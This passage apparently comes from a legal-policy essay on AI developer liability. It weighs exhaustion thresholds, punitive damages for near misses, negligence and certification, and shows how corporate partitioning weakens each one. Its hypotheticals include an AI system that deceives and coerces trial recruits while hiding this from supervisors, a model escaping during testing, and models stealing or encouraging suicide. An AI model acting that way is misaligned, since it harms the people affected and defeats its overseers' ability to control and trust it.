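A company may take less care if its competitors will pay for the harm it causes. Friedman's simplest answer is an exhaustion threshold, under which competitors pay nothing until the company responsible has spent everything it has. That company would then have as much to lose as it does under present law. He also considers lending money to a company before it fails, for instance if it is close to an important safety discovery.

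Partitioning would badly weaken the exhaustion threshold. Suppose there are five groups like the one in the example, with equal shares, and one of them moves its hazardous work to a company with $50 million. After a $1 billion accident, that company's money runs out almost at once, and the other four groups pay $237.5 million each. Victims collect everything they are owed, but the group that separated still saves as much as before, and its rivals bear the loss instead of the victims. A loan wouldn't help, since the company would have nothing to repay it with.

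The rivals would be better placed than victims to object. With a 2% chance of an accident, each would expect to lose $4.75 million and would know about the danger in advance. They could demand a guarantee from the parent before letting its subsidiary join their mutual, much as American Nuclear Insurers demanded letters from the parents of reactor companies. But competitors guard their research closely, so one may not learn how another runs its safety tests until it has to pay for the resulting accident.

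If all five groups separated, the scheme would fail, because the companies liable for each other's damages would have only $250 million between them and victims would collect 25 cents per dollar. To prevent this, the law would have to treat each corporate group as a single company, both in deciding whether the company responsible could pay and in dividing the remaining bill. The five groups would then have $25 billion between them, and a group would gain nothing by separating.

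Friedman acknowledges that his scheme also depends on ordinary liability law. If victims can rarely prove that any developer is liable, there will rarely be unpaid damages for the other developers to share.

### Damages for near misses

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers should be strictly liable. Because a court can't make a developer pay for a disaster that bankrupts it, he proposes that courts charge for the risk of such a disaster when a smaller accident reveals it. They would do so through punitive damages, which go beyond what is needed to compensate the victim.

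In his example, an AI system recruits people for a risky drug trial by deceiving and coercing them, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury finds that deploying the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation.

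Weil concedes that courts would have to change their rules. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and they are reluctant to let the award greatly exceed compensation, whereas here it would be 200 times as large. Juries would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened, although he points out that regulators have to make similar estimates with less information. The amount is right only if a smaller accident always reveals such a risk. If that happened half the time, the award would have to be twice as large to have the same effect.

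A whole group with $5 billion could pay the $2.01 billion. If it had deployed the system through a company with $50 million, that company could pay less than 2.5% of the award. The participants might still do well, since dividing $50 million equally would give each of them five times their actual harm. But the award was meant to make the developer take account of a $2 billion risk, and the developer would account for only $50 million. Partitioning is especially damaging to this proposal, which depends on finding cases in which the developer can pay, because a thinly funded company couldn't pay the award for even a modest accident.

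As a partial remedy, Weil would require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their models, or to raise enough capital to insure themselves. A developer that could do neither would not be allowed to deploy the model. The money would have to belong to the company that faced the claim, and the policy would have to cover punitive damages.

The insurance requirement would leave a gap if it applied only at deployment. If a training company built the model and an affiliate sold access, only the affiliate would need insurance. If the model escaped during a test or someone stole its weights before deployment, victims would have claims against a training company that had not been required to insure. Requiring insurance from the start of training would close the gap.

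Weil opposes a cap like the one for nuclear power. He argues that society can accept a limit on the nuclear industry's liability because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He therefore wants AI developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes. This is a strong argument against a cap on its own, because such a cap removes any reason to prevent harm above it. But removing the statutory cap doesn't make a developer bear the risk if its owners can create a much lower implicit cap by moving the work into a thinly funded company.

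### Negligence when the defendant can't pay

To argue for negligence over strict liability, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has less than $1 trillion and can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, but the more profitable release could do $5 trillion of damage and the safer one $1 trillion. Under strict liability, a catastrophe would take everything the developer has whichever release it chose, so it has no reason to choose the safer one. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care, and it would then owe nothing.

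Ramakrishnan also argues that the liability rule affects how companies make decisions. Under a negligence rule, a developer's chief lawyer can tell executives that better testing may save the company after a disaster. The lawyer can't say that under strict liability, and safety decisions may fall to people who worry less about risk.

The value of a chance to escape liability depends on how much the developer has to lose. Suppose that a catastrophe has a 1% probability and that a precaution would raise the developer's chance of winning in court afterwards by ten percentage points. If the developer has $800 billion to lose, the precaution is worth $800 million. If the group has moved the work to a company with $500 million, the precaution is worth $500,000. Partitioning can therefore remove almost all of this incentive to take the precaution.

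A negligence rule reduces the incentive to separate. In the worked example, a whole group that takes care owes nothing under negligence, so it bears only the $5 million cost of care. If separation itself costs $5 million, separating would cost the group $6 million in total, so it stays whole and takes care. No cap could achieve this under strict liability. If separation cost less than $4 million, the group would separate and take no care. Requiring the company to hold $300 million would prevent this, because a careless company would then expect to lose $6 million, more than the cost of care.

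This result is worse for victims. If a careful group has an accident anyway, its victims collect nothing, whereas strict liability with required funds would have given them at least $600 million.

Victims must also prove negligence, which is a real weakness of this kind of liability. The Future of Life Institute (2026) calls the burden impossible because decisions about design, training and safety are hidden inside a few developers. That overstates the problem, since lawsuits can force companies to hand over documents. In the example, a careless group that stayed whole would expect to pay $20 million if victims could always prove negligence. If they could prove it only a quarter of the time, it would expect to pay $5 million, no more than the cost of care. If they could prove it less often than that, a group would stop taking care.

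To make negligence easier to prove, Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer it from some kinds of model behaviour. If a model stole money or encouraged a user to commit suicide, for example, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer had done wrong. The developer could still try to prove that it had been careful, so it would have some reason to take precautions even against harm it couldn't pay for.

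Weil also argued, in a 2026 manuscript, that negligence law can't deal with failures that no known precaution would prevent, because a court couldn't name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model that could fail in this way can itself be careless. Courts have held that a drug company may be negligent for selling a drug that is too dangerous for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer defended itself by saying that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have all claimed to have taken reasonable precautions.

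His reply is convincing for extreme cases but less so for ordinary ones, where a jury is likely to compare a developer with its competitors. Trout notes that courts often judge reasonable care by industry practice. If the whole industry tests too little, a developer that does the same may escape liability. An insurer that covered every frontier developer would have a reason to oppose higher standards, because they would make more of its customers liable. He therefore thinks compulsory insurance works better with strict liability, under which the insurer pays for all the harm up to the policy limit.

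Another possibility is to decide before an accident what counts as adequate care. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that opt in. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort liability when customers misuse their models.

If certification required the $5 million of care in the example and removed all liability, a whole group would pay $5 million instead of $15 million. But the separate company expects to lose only $1 million without certification, so it would not spend $5 million to get it. Its implicit cap already provides most of the protection that the scheme offers, without requiring any care. If separation cost less than $4 million, the group would choose the separate company over certification, so the companies most in need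 of supervision could stay out of the scheme.
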